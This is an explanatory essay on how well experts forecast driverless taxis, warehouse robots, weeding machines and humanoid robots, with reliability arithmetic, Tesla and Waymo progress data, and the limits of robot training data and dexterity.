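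Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who taught at MIT and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has tracked such promises. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reviews 20 predictions by senior executives that he had collected by 2017. Eighteen were due to come true by the end of 2025. By his count, none of those 18 came true on time or has come true since.

Brooks's verdict depends partly on a strict definition of self-driving, under which a car that gets advice from remote staff doesn't qualify. Tesla's more recent promises failed regardless of how self-driving is defined. In October 2025 Musk said the Austin robotaxi fleet would grow to 500 cars by the end of the year, and a month later he said it would double, which would have made about 60. He also wanted the service to be operating in Phoenix, San Francisco, Miami, Las Vegas, Dallas and Houston by the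 end of the year, but Brooks reports that it was operating in none of them.

A chief executive who promises driverless cars within two years may be trying to attract investors, customers or engineers, so such promises are poor evidence of what informed people privately believed. But they show that the public heard a lot of optimism about driverless cars after 2015. Someone who remembers that period could conclude that the cars arrived years late.

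### Ten cities by July 2023

Bets are better evidence than promises because the forecaster loses something by being wrong. In early 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, bet at even odds that the public would be able to take self-driving taxis in ten US cities by July 2023. So many people disagreed with him that he made about a dozen similar bets. He put the probability at 60% that April, between 50% and 60% by mid-2017, and less than 50% by 2018.

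He lost because Phoenix was the only city that clearly qualified at the deadline. Waymo and Cruise were also carrying passengers in San Francisco, but people had to join a waiting list, and Cruise limited many of them to night rides in half the city.

Christiano recalled that nearly everyone he talked to in technology and academia thought 50% was too high, and that three people who worked on self-driving cars called it crazy. His circle may not have been typical, and people who want to bet against an optimist are bound to be sceptical. But their view fits the 2016 survey, in which researchers gave automated truck driving an even chance by 2027 and so would presumably have given driverless taxis in ten cities a lower chance by 2023.

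One lost bet says little about how wrong a probability was. If the true chance was 60%, Christiano would have lost 40% of the time. If it was 10%, he would have lost 90% of the time. The result therefore favours the 10% forecaster by

0.9 ÷ 0.4 = 2.25 to 1,

which is modest evidence. The dozen bets don't multiply it, because they all depended on the same event. Looking back, Christiano thought that he should have said 30% to 40%, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%.

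In 2023 he made a new forecast, with a median of two and a half years until the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest US cities. He thought this was equally likely to happen before or after about January 2026. We can test this forecast against Waymo's expansion.

| Period | Cities Waymo added | Total among the 50 largest |
|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2024 | Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles | 3 |
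| 2025 | Austin, Atlanta | 5 |
| January to August 2026 | Six, including Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando | at least 9 |
| September 2026 | Denver, San Diego, Tampa | at least 11 |

Orlando is too small to count, and Tampa is close to the cut-off. Counting Zoox's service in Las Vegas would add a city, as would counting San Jose separately from San Francisco. Even with both, there were only seven cities at the start of 2026. The tenth was therefore added after Christiano's median date but no later than September, so his median was at most eight months too early. His original bet was about three years too early.

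Some of the 2016 bets set a harder condition, that the cars could handle more than half of a city's commutes, allowing for weather and the boundaries of the service area. His 2023 median for that version was a year later, about January 2027. Many commuters need freeways, so this version became harder to meet when Waymo took its cars off freeways in May 2026 and again in November.

### Brooks's scorecard

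On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and spaceflight, and promised to review it every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than", so they are wrong only if the event happens before the stated year. The following predictions bear most directly on driverless taxis.

| Event in the United States | No earlier than | Position in late 2026 |
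|---|---|---|
| Service in ten major cities, in cars that people also drive at other times | 2025 | Ten cities in 2026, but in dedicated taxis |
| The same kind of service in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | 14 cities |
| Travel between any two points in part of one major city | 2032 | Something close to it in San Francisco in 2024 |
| Service on every street in Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | 2035 | Not yet |
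| A major city closes a sizeable area to human drivers | 2027 | None |

The fifty-city forecast is almost certain to prove correct. Waymo went from five cities to 14 in the first nine months of 2026, and at that rate it would have 29 at the end of 2027. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) declared this forecast correct 18 months early, even though he counted services that use remote staff, which made the forecast harder to meet.

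Brooks treated the third row differently. He acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this" eight years earlier than he had predicted, but he declined to mark the forecast as simply wrong. He instead created a separate category for achievements that look like what he had forecast but differ from what the industry had promised.

His main reason is that the cars depend on customer agents, remote staff and gig workers who close doors. He argues that in 2018 everyone understood a self-driving car to be one that needed none of this. He also complains that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him at his house, which is on a steep San Francisco hill, so the service isn't quite door to door.

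The second complaint is relevant because the forecast specified arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points. But Brooks's note beside the forecast described the standard as what Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis could do, and a passenger who walks the last few metres still gets most of that service.

The argument about remote staff is a weaker defence. The 2018 forecast said "driverless" and did not mention remote advice, which the Level 4 standard allows. Brooks had raised the objection by January 2024, after Cruise admitted how often its staff intervened, so he did not invent it to explain away Waymo's success. But if Waymo-style services count towards the forecast for fifty cities, they should also count towards the forecast for one city, which would make him eight years too pessimistic about the first city.

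How much the objection matters also depends on how often the cars need help. Brooks wrote that people believe it happens every few miles. Waymo drove about 560,000 miles a day in spring 2026 and has about 70 remote staff on duty at a time. If each car asked for help every three miles, those 70 people would have to answer about 187,000 requests a day, which leaves

70 × 1,440 minutes ÷ 187,000 = 0.54 minutes,

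or 32 seconds, for each one, with no idle time at all. That is possible if most requests are quick yes-or-no questions, but not if staff regularly have to work out what is going on. Even at that rate, the software would be driving on its own between requests.

Brooks's overall score also slightly overstates his accuracy, because a "no earlier than" forecast counts as correct if the event comes late or never happens. He said that no public freeway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021, and that forecast was correct even though there is still no such lane in 2026. He took more risk when he also gave a latest date, as in his forecast that some major city would ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031. He now considers that forecast in grave danger, because no city except perhaps Singapore has thought about such a ban. He says he has been slightly too optimistic overall.

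The dates also show that Brooks thought the hardest part would be picking people up anywhere. He expected driverless taxis to begin with marked stops, like buses, and allowed for fifty cities with such a service four years before a car could pick people up anywhere in even one. Waymo instead offered nearly door-to-door rides in San Francisco when it operated in only three cities. Brooks overestimated how long the driving itself would take but was much closer on how slowly a working service would spread. He attributes the difference to research, publicity and deployment moving at different speeds.

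His remaining forecasts are among the few current ones with dates. He still expects no complete driverless taxi service before 2035 in Greenwich Village or Cambridgeport, where the streets are narrow and crowded. He expects the success of driverless taxis in the United States to depend on Waymo and Zoox, and he thinks the rate of human intervention is the figure to watch because it determines whether the companies can make money. Christiano said in 2023 that he would take his original ten-city bet again at even odds with a deadline of July 2028, and he would already have won the simple version of that bet.

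### Warehouses and weeding

The surveys show that forecasters gave little attention to warehouse work and weeding. By 2023 the researchers' list had grown to 39 tasks and four occupations, and none of them involved a warehouse or a farm. The tasks closest to warehouse work involve laundry and LEGO, which need some of the same dexterity as picking and stowing. Nothing on the list resembles telling a weed from a crop in an open field, but respondents did forecast when a machine would recognise an object after seeing one picture of it. That ability would make a weeding machine much easier to adapt.

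Brooks's 2018 list has the same gap. In the closest entry, he predicted that dexterous robot hands would become generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hoped, by 2040. Amazon's stowing robot doesn't contradict this, since it has no fingers. But it shows that a forecast about robot hands is a poor guide to warehouse automation, because engineers can sometimes automate a task without building hands.

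In his 1991 list, Moravec predicted that robots would do both warehouse work and weeding in the 2000s. Robots that carry shelves reached warehouses at about that time, but only in buildings arranged to suit them. Machines that weed among growing crops came more than a decade later than he expected, and neither kind of machine can do the other's work. The one early forecast that covers both jobs was therefore too optimistic, whereas in the "decades away" story forecasters were too pessimistic.

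Experts had hardly any expectations about these two jobs, so nobody can say that progress exceeded what they expected. People may be surprised by a weeding machine today, but their surprise is weak evidence that forecasters misjudged how hard the task was, since most forecasters had never considered the question.

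## Why did it take so long to get from a demonstration to a service?

Google's cars finished their ten 100-mile test routes in 2010, but Waymo didn't open a driverless taxi service to the public until 2020. Reliability was the main reason for the delay. As engineers made failures rarer, the remaining ones took more driving to find. Regulation, cost and the supply of cars have mattered more since the service opened. Warehouse work and weeding help separate these causes, because mistakes there do much less harm and fewer rules restrict deployment.

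### The delays compared

| Work | First convincing demonstration | First commercial use | Use at scale | Cost of one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi | 2010 | 2020 | 500,000 rides a week in March 2026 | Anything from a short delay to a death |
| Carrying shelves in a warehouse | 2000s | 2000s | Over 100,000 robots at Amazon by 2019 | Usually a delay |
| Picking and stowing on crowded shelves | 2015 to 2017 | About 2025, as a pilot | Not yet | A dropped or damaged item |
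| Spraying any plant on bare ground | Early 1970s | 1990s | Large fallow fields since the 1990s | Wasted spray or a surviving weed |
| Spraying weeds among crops | 2016 | Early 2020s | Five million acres in 2025 | Wasted spray or a surviving weed |

The length of each delay depends on which demonstration you count from. The delay was 33 years for driving, counting from Dickmanns's drive on an empty autobahn in 1987, and more than 20 years for weeding among crops, counting from the tomato machine of 1999. The table uses later demonstrations for these two tasks, which came closer to what a customer would want.

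The harm that errors can do may explain part of the wait, but it can't explain all of it. Sprayers that recognise weeds among crops went from a field trial to millions of acres in nine years, while driverless taxis, whose errors are more dangerous, needed 16 years to reach 500,000 rides a week. But picking and stowing have been slow to automate even though dropping an item does little harm, and the simple sensors for bare ground took about twenty years to reach large fields.

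### The arithmetic of reliability

Suppose a car fails once every 1,000 miles, and that nine kinds of failure are fairly common, 90 are each a hundred times rarer, 900 are each a hundred times rarer than those, and so on.

| Kinds of failure | Each kind occurs once every | Miles between failures after engineers fix these and all commoner kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10,000 miles | 10,000 |
| 90 | 1 million miles | 100,000 |
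| 900 | 100 million miles | 1 million |

Each tenfold improvement requires fixing ten times as many kinds of failure, and each kind takes a hundred times as much driving to find. A hundred test cars that each drive 150 miles a day would meet a particular failure from the first row about every 16 hours, one from the second row every 67 days, and one from the third every 18 years. Waymo's fleet, which drove about 560,000 miles a day in spring 2026, would meet a particular third-row failure every six months at that pace. A company therefore needs a large fleet to find rare failures quickly, but it can't safely run a large driverless fleet until it has fixed most of them. Safety drivers and simulation get around part of this problem.

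Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, described the same difficulty to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025. He called it a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, reaching 99% adds a second, and 99.9% adds a third. He thinks each nine takes the same amount of work. He estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there and said that more remained.

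The reliability a service needs depends partly on its size. At 500,000 rides a week, a system that completes 99.9% of its rides without a serious mistake would make 500 serious mistakes a week. At 99.9999%, it would make one every two weeks.

Experience taught Karpathy to distrust demonstrations. In about 2014, a friend at Google's self-driving car project took him for a drive around Palo Alto that he remembers as perfect, and he thought the product was very close. He believes the gap between demonstration and product is widest where failures do serious harm, including in software that guards people's personal data.

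His claim that every nine takes the same work is more optimistic than the invented example, in which the number of repairs grows tenfold each time. Repairs could grow that fast while the work stays the same if engineers' methods improve, so that one round of training fixes many kinds of failure. In a March 2026 episode of the podcast Cheeky Pint, Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, said that EMMA, the company's research model built on the general-purpose Gemini, drives well in normal conditions. He called this approach "orders of magnitude away" from what a driverless car needs, though it might be enough for a product that a driver supervises. A better general model can therefore make a demonstration much easier to build but leave the service nearly as hard.

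### METR's estimate for Tesla

METR, a research group that measures the abilities of AI systems, tried to measure the pace of improvement. In July 2025, its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared Tesla's Full Self-Driving with AI systems that write software and answer questions. The comparison used the 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the AI system has a 50% chance of completing it.

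For driving, METR started with the average distance between disengagements, the moments when the driver takes over. The figures came from a website where Tesla owners record them. METR gave city and highway miles equal weight and assumed speeds of 30 and 60 miles an hour to turn miles into minutes. If a system fails at a constant rate, on average once every k minutes, the probability that it drives for t minutes without failing is

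P(no failure) = e^(−t/k).

Setting this to one half gives

t = k × ln 2 ≈ 0.69k.

For example, Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla's then-latest version went about 340 miles between critical disengagements, according to the FSD Community Tracker. The tracker counts a disengagement as critical if it involves safety, such as preventing a crash or stopping the car from running a red light. Driving half of the 340 miles at each speed takes 510 minutes, so the 50% horizon is about 353 minutes, or almost six hours. The same failure rate means a critical disengagement on about one 15-minute ride in 34. Counting every disengagement would give a shorter horizon.

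METR found that Tesla's horizon had grown by about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. For software and reasoning tasks the doubling time was two to six months. A hundredfold gain takes

log₂(100) = 6.6 doublings,

which is about 11 years at Tesla's pace and between one and just over three years at the others'.

Karpathy's recollection of two or three nines in five years implies a hundredfold to thousandfold improvement, while METR's rate gives only eightfold over the same time. The two figures cover different periods, and Karpathy wasn't sure of his count, so METR's figure is probably the better guide to what Tesla's customers experienced.

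### How far the estimate can be trusted

METR warns that owners may use the system only where they expect it to work well. It considers the absence of Waymo a bigger problem, because Waymo's driverless service was probably far ahead of Tesla's. The estimate covers only Tesla because Waymo doesn't publish the data METR would need.

The comparison is also uneven because the driving data come from public roads, while the software and reasoning figures come from tests that are easy to run and score. METR expects such tests to be easier than real work and doesn't know whether performance on real work improves at the same rate. The difference between road data and test data may explain part of the gap between 20 months and two to six months.

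Official disengagement figures for cars that companies test in California are some evidence that progress was slow. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), the best manufacturer's rate fell from 195 disengagements per million miles in 2016 to 76 in 2019. The distance between disengagements therefore doubled about every 26 months. But the rate can also fall because test drivers come to trust the car more, even if the software hasn't changed.

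Disengagement rates make poor forecasts. Waymo's rate fell by three-quarters in a single year, from 0.80 per 1,000 miles in 2015 to 0.20 in 2016. WonderHowTo's *2016 Disengagement Reports Show Waymo Absolutely Crushing the Competition on Every Single Metric* calculated that if this continued for three more years, the distance between disengagements would pass 300,000 miles in 2019. The best actual figure that year was about 13,000 miles.

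Disengagement figures are also unreliable for comparing companies. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) put Waymo at 11,000 miles per disengagement. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a press release from an advocacy group, put Waymo at 19,234 miles in 2025 and Zoox at 60,682. Taken literally, these figures would mean that Waymo improved little in the seven years in which it launched its driverless service, and that Zoox was three times better. The companies probably test in different conditions and record different things, as Robohub had already complained.

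METR has kept updating its software measurements, most recently in May 2026, but *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* contains no newer estimate for driving. Roth's personal blog post *The Tracker Shows a Collapse* uses the same owners' data up to June 2026. The distance between critical disengagements rose from 128 miles in an early version to about 1,950, with a fitted doubling time of just under a year. At that pace, a hundredfold gain would take a little over six years instead of 11.

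The fit rests on six points and gives the newest the most weight. One version briefly appeared to average 9,300 city miles per failure, because only a few owners had it and they had recorded few failures. The figure dropped as more people drove with it. But even the lower later figures are several times better than the 340 miles of mid-2025, so METR's estimate of 20 months looks too slow for the period since it was made.

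Tesla also started a driverless service earlier than the trend predicted. Roth estimated that Waymo had removed its safety drivers at roughly 48,000 miles between disengagements and projected that Tesla would reach that level around 2031. But Tesla's taxis drove 3.1 million driverless miles without an injury between January and 18 October 2026, according to the company's own figures in TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026).

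If those taxis had had critical disengagements as often as owners' cars, they would have had about 1,600 in that distance. Tesla's taxis run only in areas and at hours that the company chooses, so they probably had fewer, and many critical disengagements would not have ended in a crash. A company can open a limited service long before its system is reliable on every road. In December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the total may include supervised driving.

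### Brooks's four time scales

Making the cars reliable accounts for only part of the delay. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), Brooks argued that people make bad forecasts because they confuse four processes that move at different speeds.

| Process | How long it takes, according to Brooks |
|---|---|
| Research, from first idea to solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer |
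| Hype | Months to go from obscurity to the business press |
| Deployment at scale | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware |
| Reshaping the economy | More than 50 years of deployment at scale |

His example of software that spread slowly is Linux, a free operating system that began in 1991. Every computer science graduate student knew of it within five years, but Microsoft didn't adopt it until 2012. For driving, he lists a talk on Dickmanns's car in 1987, the 2007 DARPA contest that made such cars seem practical, his own first ride in a Google car in 2012 and a Waymo ride in 2026. He considers Waymo's fleet tiny even compared with the number of cars in San Francisco.

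The distinction explains how the promises of 2016 could be off by years even though the research was sound. Executives mistook the pace of hype, or of laboratory progress, for the pace of deployment. Brooks's specific durations are less convincing because he bases them on examples he chose. When a reader suggested that the cycles might be getting shorter, he replied that this was the usual mistake of thinking "this time is different", but he gave no measurements.

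It is unclear how quickly Waymo will expand. Its weekly rides rose tenfold between May 2024 and March 2026. If its mileage kept growing that fast, its share of miles driven in the US would rise from one in 16,000 to one in 100 in about four years. But its rides in California grew by only 50% in the year to September 2026, and at that pace the same increase would take more than 12 years. See & Spray reached five million acres about four years after launch, which is quick by Brooks's standard, though that was still under 3% of the acreage of the main American crops.

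### Technology, regulation, cost or manufacturing?

Picking and stowing progressed slowly because of technical problems, not regulation. Amazon owns the buildings and needs no permit to let a robot handle an item, yet eight years after its last public contest the robots were still at the pilot stage. Weeding among crops was also held up by a technical problem, and commercial machines followed within a few years once neural networks could recognise the weeds. Dolgov similarly said on Cheeky Pint that Waymo could not have launched successfully in 2015, because it still needed later advances in AI and computing.

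This leaves open whether the next task will take as long. Patel suggested to Karpathy that much of the decade went into building basic perception and common sense, which newer general models supply from the start. Karpathy was not sure how much of this they supply, and pointed out that they still make many mistakes.

Rules have mattered more for driving, but mostly in particular places. California still requires an employee in Tesla's taxis, but most of the fleet is in Texas and Florida, which have fewer restrictions. Even in Texas, Tesla kept an employee in every car for the first seven months. California banned Waymo from freeways in November 2026, after repeated failures in construction zones.

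Cost affects how fast a working machine spreads. Karpathy thinks Waymo has few cars mainly because they don't yet make economic sense, and empty trips add to the expense. Cheap parts have helped the other machines. Brooks (2025), in *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, attributes much of the recent growth in robotics to components that other industries had made cheap, such as smartphone cameras, scooter motors and three-dollar processors. A lack of such parts may be one reason the plant sensors of the 1970s took so long to reach large farms.

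Labour costs also differ between warehouse robots and driverless taxis. Brooks reports that the robots from his own company, Robust AI, have no remote operators, because any worker nearby can grab one and redirect it. A driverless taxi has no workers nearby, so the company running it has to pay for remote staff and for people to fetch stranded cars.

Manufacturing starts to matter once the software can drive alone, as Tesla and Waymo show most clearly. Tesla builds about 1.8 million cars a year, but for years it could not let any of them carry passengers unsupervised. Waymo had software that could drive alone but far fewer cars. Roth reports that its manufacturing partner was aiming for 2,000 a year, and Waymo's recalls covered only about 1,400 more cars in November 2026 than in December 2025. Driving one in 100 American miles would take more than half a million cars as busy as today's. Michael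 Brous, the finance chief of the ride-hailing company Lyft, which maintains Waymo's cars in Nashville, also expects expansion to take "a long time". In Sriram's *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end*, he listed hardware, regulation, operations and a public backlash against AI as obstacles.

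## Will the same methods work for other physical jobs?

Driverless taxis, warehouse robots and weeding machines each do one job in conditions that suit them. Their methods should carry over most easily to jobs with similar conditions, such as loading parts into factory machines. Several companies are trying to build general-purpose robots that can work outside those conditions. In a 2026 test, one company's robot did housework in homes it had never entered, but it failed in 44% of attempts.

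### What the three successes had in common

Each machine has a narrow task. A Waymo car, for example, carries passengers but doesn't load their luggage. People have arranged or mapped the setting, whether it is a fenced warehouse floor, a field planted in rows or a city that Waymo has driven beforehand. Machines already in use supply much of the training data. Each machine also has a safe fallback when the software can't handle a situation. The car stops and signals for help, the stowing robot keeps hold of the item, and the sprayer has a driver in the cab.

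Waymo's trouble on freeways, where its cars can't safely stop to wait for advice, shows how important a safe fallback is. But a sufficiently controlled setting can make up for a lack of data, as it did for the first shelf-carrying robots.

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg advises companies to choose a first job in which the objects vary but the task and surroundings hardly do. People handle the exceptions, and engineers use the robots' recordings to improve the robots and move on to a related job. Ambi Robotics expanded this way from sorting packages to stacking them. Goldberg co-founded Ambi, so he is recommending his own company's strategy, but Waymo and Deere expanded in much the same way.

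Loading metal parts into a factory machine meets all four conditions. Picking apples meets most of them. A grower can plant and prune trees to suit a machine, and a missed apple does no harm, but someone has to collect the first training data. Wiring a house involves dozens of different tasks in a building that is still changing. Helping a frail person out of bed is harder still, because a robot can't safely stop halfway. Brooks wrote in mid-2026 that nobody had shown a robot that could do even one such care task repeatedly.

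### How a robot foundation model works

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that engineers train on data from many tasks or robots and then adapt to particular jobs. If such a model could learn a new job from a few examples, companies would no longer need a fleet of robots already doing that job to collect training data.

Engineers usually start with a network that has already learned from images and text. It can connect the word "towel" with pictures of towels, but it can't move anything. The start-up Physical Intelligence built its π0.7 model on Gemma 3, an open Google model with four billion weights, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

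People then demonstrate tasks by operating robots remotely, often hundreds of times per task. The computer records the instruction, the camera images and the position of every joint. Engineers attach a smaller network to the model to output movements (860 million weights in π0.7), and train the model to produce the movements the person made next.

The obvious loss is the squared difference between the model's movement and the person's, but it works badly when there are several good ways to do something. Suppose demonstrators reach for a towel's left corner in half of the recordings and for its right corner, 20 centimetres away, in the rest. The squared error is smallest if the robot always reaches for the point halfway between them, where there is no corner.

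A common remedy is to teach the network to turn random numbers into movements. During training, the computer mixes each demonstrated movement with random noise:

x = (1 − s) × noise + s × movement,

where s is a number between 0 and 1. The network sees x, s and the camera images, and learns to predict the difference between the movement and the noise. When the robot has to act, the computer starts from new noise and adds the network's predictions in small steps as s rises from 0 to 1. Depending on the starting noise, the result is a reach for the left corner or the right one, but seldom for the middle. The robot carries out a short stretch of movement, takes new pictures and repeats the process.

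### The strongest results of 2026

Robots do much better on tasks and objects they have trained with than in new places. *RxBrain* (2026) describes a model that its developers trained on three tasks and then tested 100 times on each with real robots. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes around San Francisco. 爱范儿, a Chinese technology outlet, reports the number of trials in *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026).

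| Model | Task | Trials | Success | What was new to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RxBrain | Setting a table | 100 | 97% | Not the task |
| RxBrain | Folding and storing glasses | 100 | 95% | Not the task |
| RxBrain | Picking up rubbish | 100 | 68% | Not the task |
| Helix 2.5 | Tidying toys, folding towels and making beds | 420 in all | 56% | The homes and the objects |

Figure ran the Helix test itself but set strict rules, which Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes. The robot had practised the three tasks elsewhere, and Figure made no adjustments for individual homes. To tidy a room, it had to put all 13 to 15 toys into a basket, taking at most a minute for each. A folded towel counted only if its four corners met within an inch. Partial success earned no credit, and an attempt failed if a person stepped in for safety.

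Requiring the whole task makes the success rate look low beside the robot's skill at each step. A robot that puts away each toy with 96% reliability will clear a room of 14 toys only

0.96¹⁴ = 56%

of the time. To clear 99% of rooms, it would have to fail on no more than about one toy in 1,400, instead of one in 25.

Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model folded shirts with an 80% success rate on a type of robot for which its training data included no folding, according to The Decoder. The data did include other robots folding laundry, so the model applied a skill it had already learned to a new type of robot. With so much training data, it is hard to establish that any task is entirely new to a model.

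General language models have recently overtaken models designed for robots on tests of robot control. They write code that moves the robot, look at the result and revise the code. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 second. Across five sets of tasks, the share that the best system completed at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in three months, after rising only eight percentage points in the year before.

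On the hardest real-robot tasks, though, the best language model fully finished only one in ten. Each finished task took about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. These figures appear to include the failed attempts, so

cost per finished task = cost per attempt ÷ success rate,

which implies about $11.50 and three minutes per attempt. At a 90% success rate, a finished task would cost about $13 even if the model itself became no cheaper. Playground projects roughly that result within a year if the pace since September continues, but a success rate of only about a quarter if progress returns to its two-year trend. The faster projection rests on little evidence, because most of the recent jump came from two models released eight days apart.

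Language models might also need far less robot data. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduced a simulation in November in which each model practises a task five times, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and is then tested on ten new scenes. A person learning a job in a new workplace does something similar.

### The shortage of robot data

Language models learn from text that people had already written for other reasons. A robot model needs recordings that pair camera images with movements, and few people had any reason to make them. Goldberg estimated in August 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view everything a large vision-language model trains on. Someone reading nonstop at 250 words a minute would read about 13 trillion words in that time. The largest set of remote-controlled robot demonstrations he knew of held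 about one year of data.

Goldberg observed that at that rate of data collection, a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years. Companies are already collecting data faster. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) presents a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of real-world movement, or about 11 years, which reduces the gap to roughly 9,000 to one. The model still completed only 57.4% of the tasks in one demanding set of simulated household jobs.

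A robot may need less data than a language model, especially for a single job. Waymo trained its research model of traffic on 447,000 hours of driving, which is only 51 years. Nobody yet knows how much data a robot would need for most manual work.

Simulation is the cheapest of the three main ways to get more data, and it works well for walking. Figure used only simulation to train the network that balances its robots, and *Introducing Helix 02* reports that the network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Handling objects is much harder to simulate because the result depends on friction and on tiny changes of shape. Goldberg points out that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

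Videos of people are another source. Goldberg estimated that YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of video, but he doubted that researchers would soon be able to recover precise finger movements from it. Figure instead collects new recordings through a phone app and wearable cameras. The company says it collects 35 minutes of new video every second, according to Леви's Russian newspaper column *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»*. At that rate, Figure would collect 2,100 years of video a year and need about 48 years to reach 100,000 years of video.

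The Helix 2.5 test is the best evidence that such video helps. Figure trained two networks on the same data for the three tasks, but first trained one of them on Index, its collection of human video. In a blind evaluation, that network succeeded in 56% of trials and the other in 9%. 爱范儿 reports that towel folding and the other test tasks each made up less than 2% of Index, but 2% of a year's uploads at the current pace would be about 40 years of video. The network may have seen a lot of towel folding, though never in these homes. Its success also suggests that a robot can learn useful things from video without precise finger movements, at least for toys and towels.

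Goldberg prefers to collect data from robots that already earn money. Ambi's machines gathered 22 years of data in four years, and ten thousand robots working 16 hours a day would collect 100,000 years of data in 15 years. But a parcel sorter repeats one task in one place, whereas every 1,000 hours of Index contains 373 tasks and 116 settings, according to Figure's *Introducing Index*. Data from working robots are therefore excellent for improving how a robot does its current job, but much less useful for teaching it an unrelated one.

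### Humanoid robots at work

Humanoid robots are shaped roughly like people, usually with two arms and two legs. Their makers hope they will take over existing jobs without anyone having to rearrange the workplace. So far they mostly carry containers and load parts, often in areas prepared for them.

Agility Robotics, an American company, has the longest record. According to company figures in GeekWire, its robot Digit has worked more than 65,000 hours for customers including the car-parts maker Schaeffler. Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, found that the business is smaller than the publicity suggests, with nine customer sites and $1.8 million in net sales. The company also claims more than $300 million in orders over several years, according to The Next Web's *Agility Robotics is reportedly going public via a $2.5B SPAC deal* (2026), but it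 still has to deliver those robots.

At a BMW plant in South Carolina, Figure's previous model put sheet-metal parts in place for welding during a ten-month pilot in 2025. It moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or one every 50 seconds. BMW added safety barriers and partitions, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes a Chinese factory where 15 humanoid robots from Leju Robotics load parts for bearings. The robots needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily, and now succeed more than 98% of the time. They take 35 to 40 seconds per part, while a skilled worker takes 15 and a fixed robot arm can take as little as 10. The factory wants humanoids because they adapt more easily when it switches to a different part.

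A robot that takes 37.5 seconds per part could load about 2,300 parts in 24 hours, more than the 1,920 a person could load in an eight-hour shift. But the robots run far less than 24 hours a day. They ran for about 1,000 hours in their first year, an average of about 67 hours each if that is the total for all 15.

These robots still need people to supervise and sometimes operate them. In November 2026 Figure advertised for a night-shift coordinator in California, at up to $45 an hour, to schedule the robots' operators, deal with breakdowns and operate robots when necessary (Hindustan Times, *US startup offers up to $45 an hour to 'babysit' humanoid robots*). The company 1X is taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 home robot whose owners can book a remote expert to supervise tasks it can't yet do.

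Videos of robots doing housework are weaker evidence than any of this. Figure has shown a humanoid emptying and reloading a dishwasher for four minutes without help, but one successful run doesn't show how often the robot fails. Brooks complains that the "homes" in such videos are film sets with wide walkways and no people. Figure later ran a test in 30 real homes, which answers part of his complaint, and counted the failures.

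Walking robots are also dangerous when they fall, which helps explain BMW's barriers. Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, notes that doubling every dimension of a robot makes it eight times as heavy. The larger robot also falls from twice the height, so it lands with 16 times the energy. He advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size humanoid while it walks. Wheels reduce the danger, but a robot on wheels can't climb stairs.

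### Is human-like dexterity more than a decade away?

In the same September 2025 essay, Brooks argued that the first profitable humanoid robot with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. His January 2026 scorecard includes the forecast that robot hands in practical use will remain "pathetic" compared to human hands beyond 2036.

His main reason is that robots lack a proper sense of touch. He describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled and dropped matches, and took four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip, and other nerves detect stretching, vibration and slipping.

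Brooks also thinks companies are collecting the wrong data. Machines learned to recognise speech only after telephone engineers had worked out which parts of the sound a listener needs. Cameras and writing had similarly captured what people need from images and language. No such technology can record and replay touch. A video of someone tightening a screw shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press. He adds that robots learn to react to what they sense at each moment, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

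One of Brooks's readers objected that sceptics had once said the same about language. Many researchers thought a machine could not master language without experiencing the things words refer to, and Brooks acknowledges in the essay that language models proved them wrong. But those models had an enormous amount of text to learn from, and there is no comparable amount of recorded touch data. Another reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently. Brooks replied that she works as a law clerk and would not be dexterous enough for factory work or nursing.

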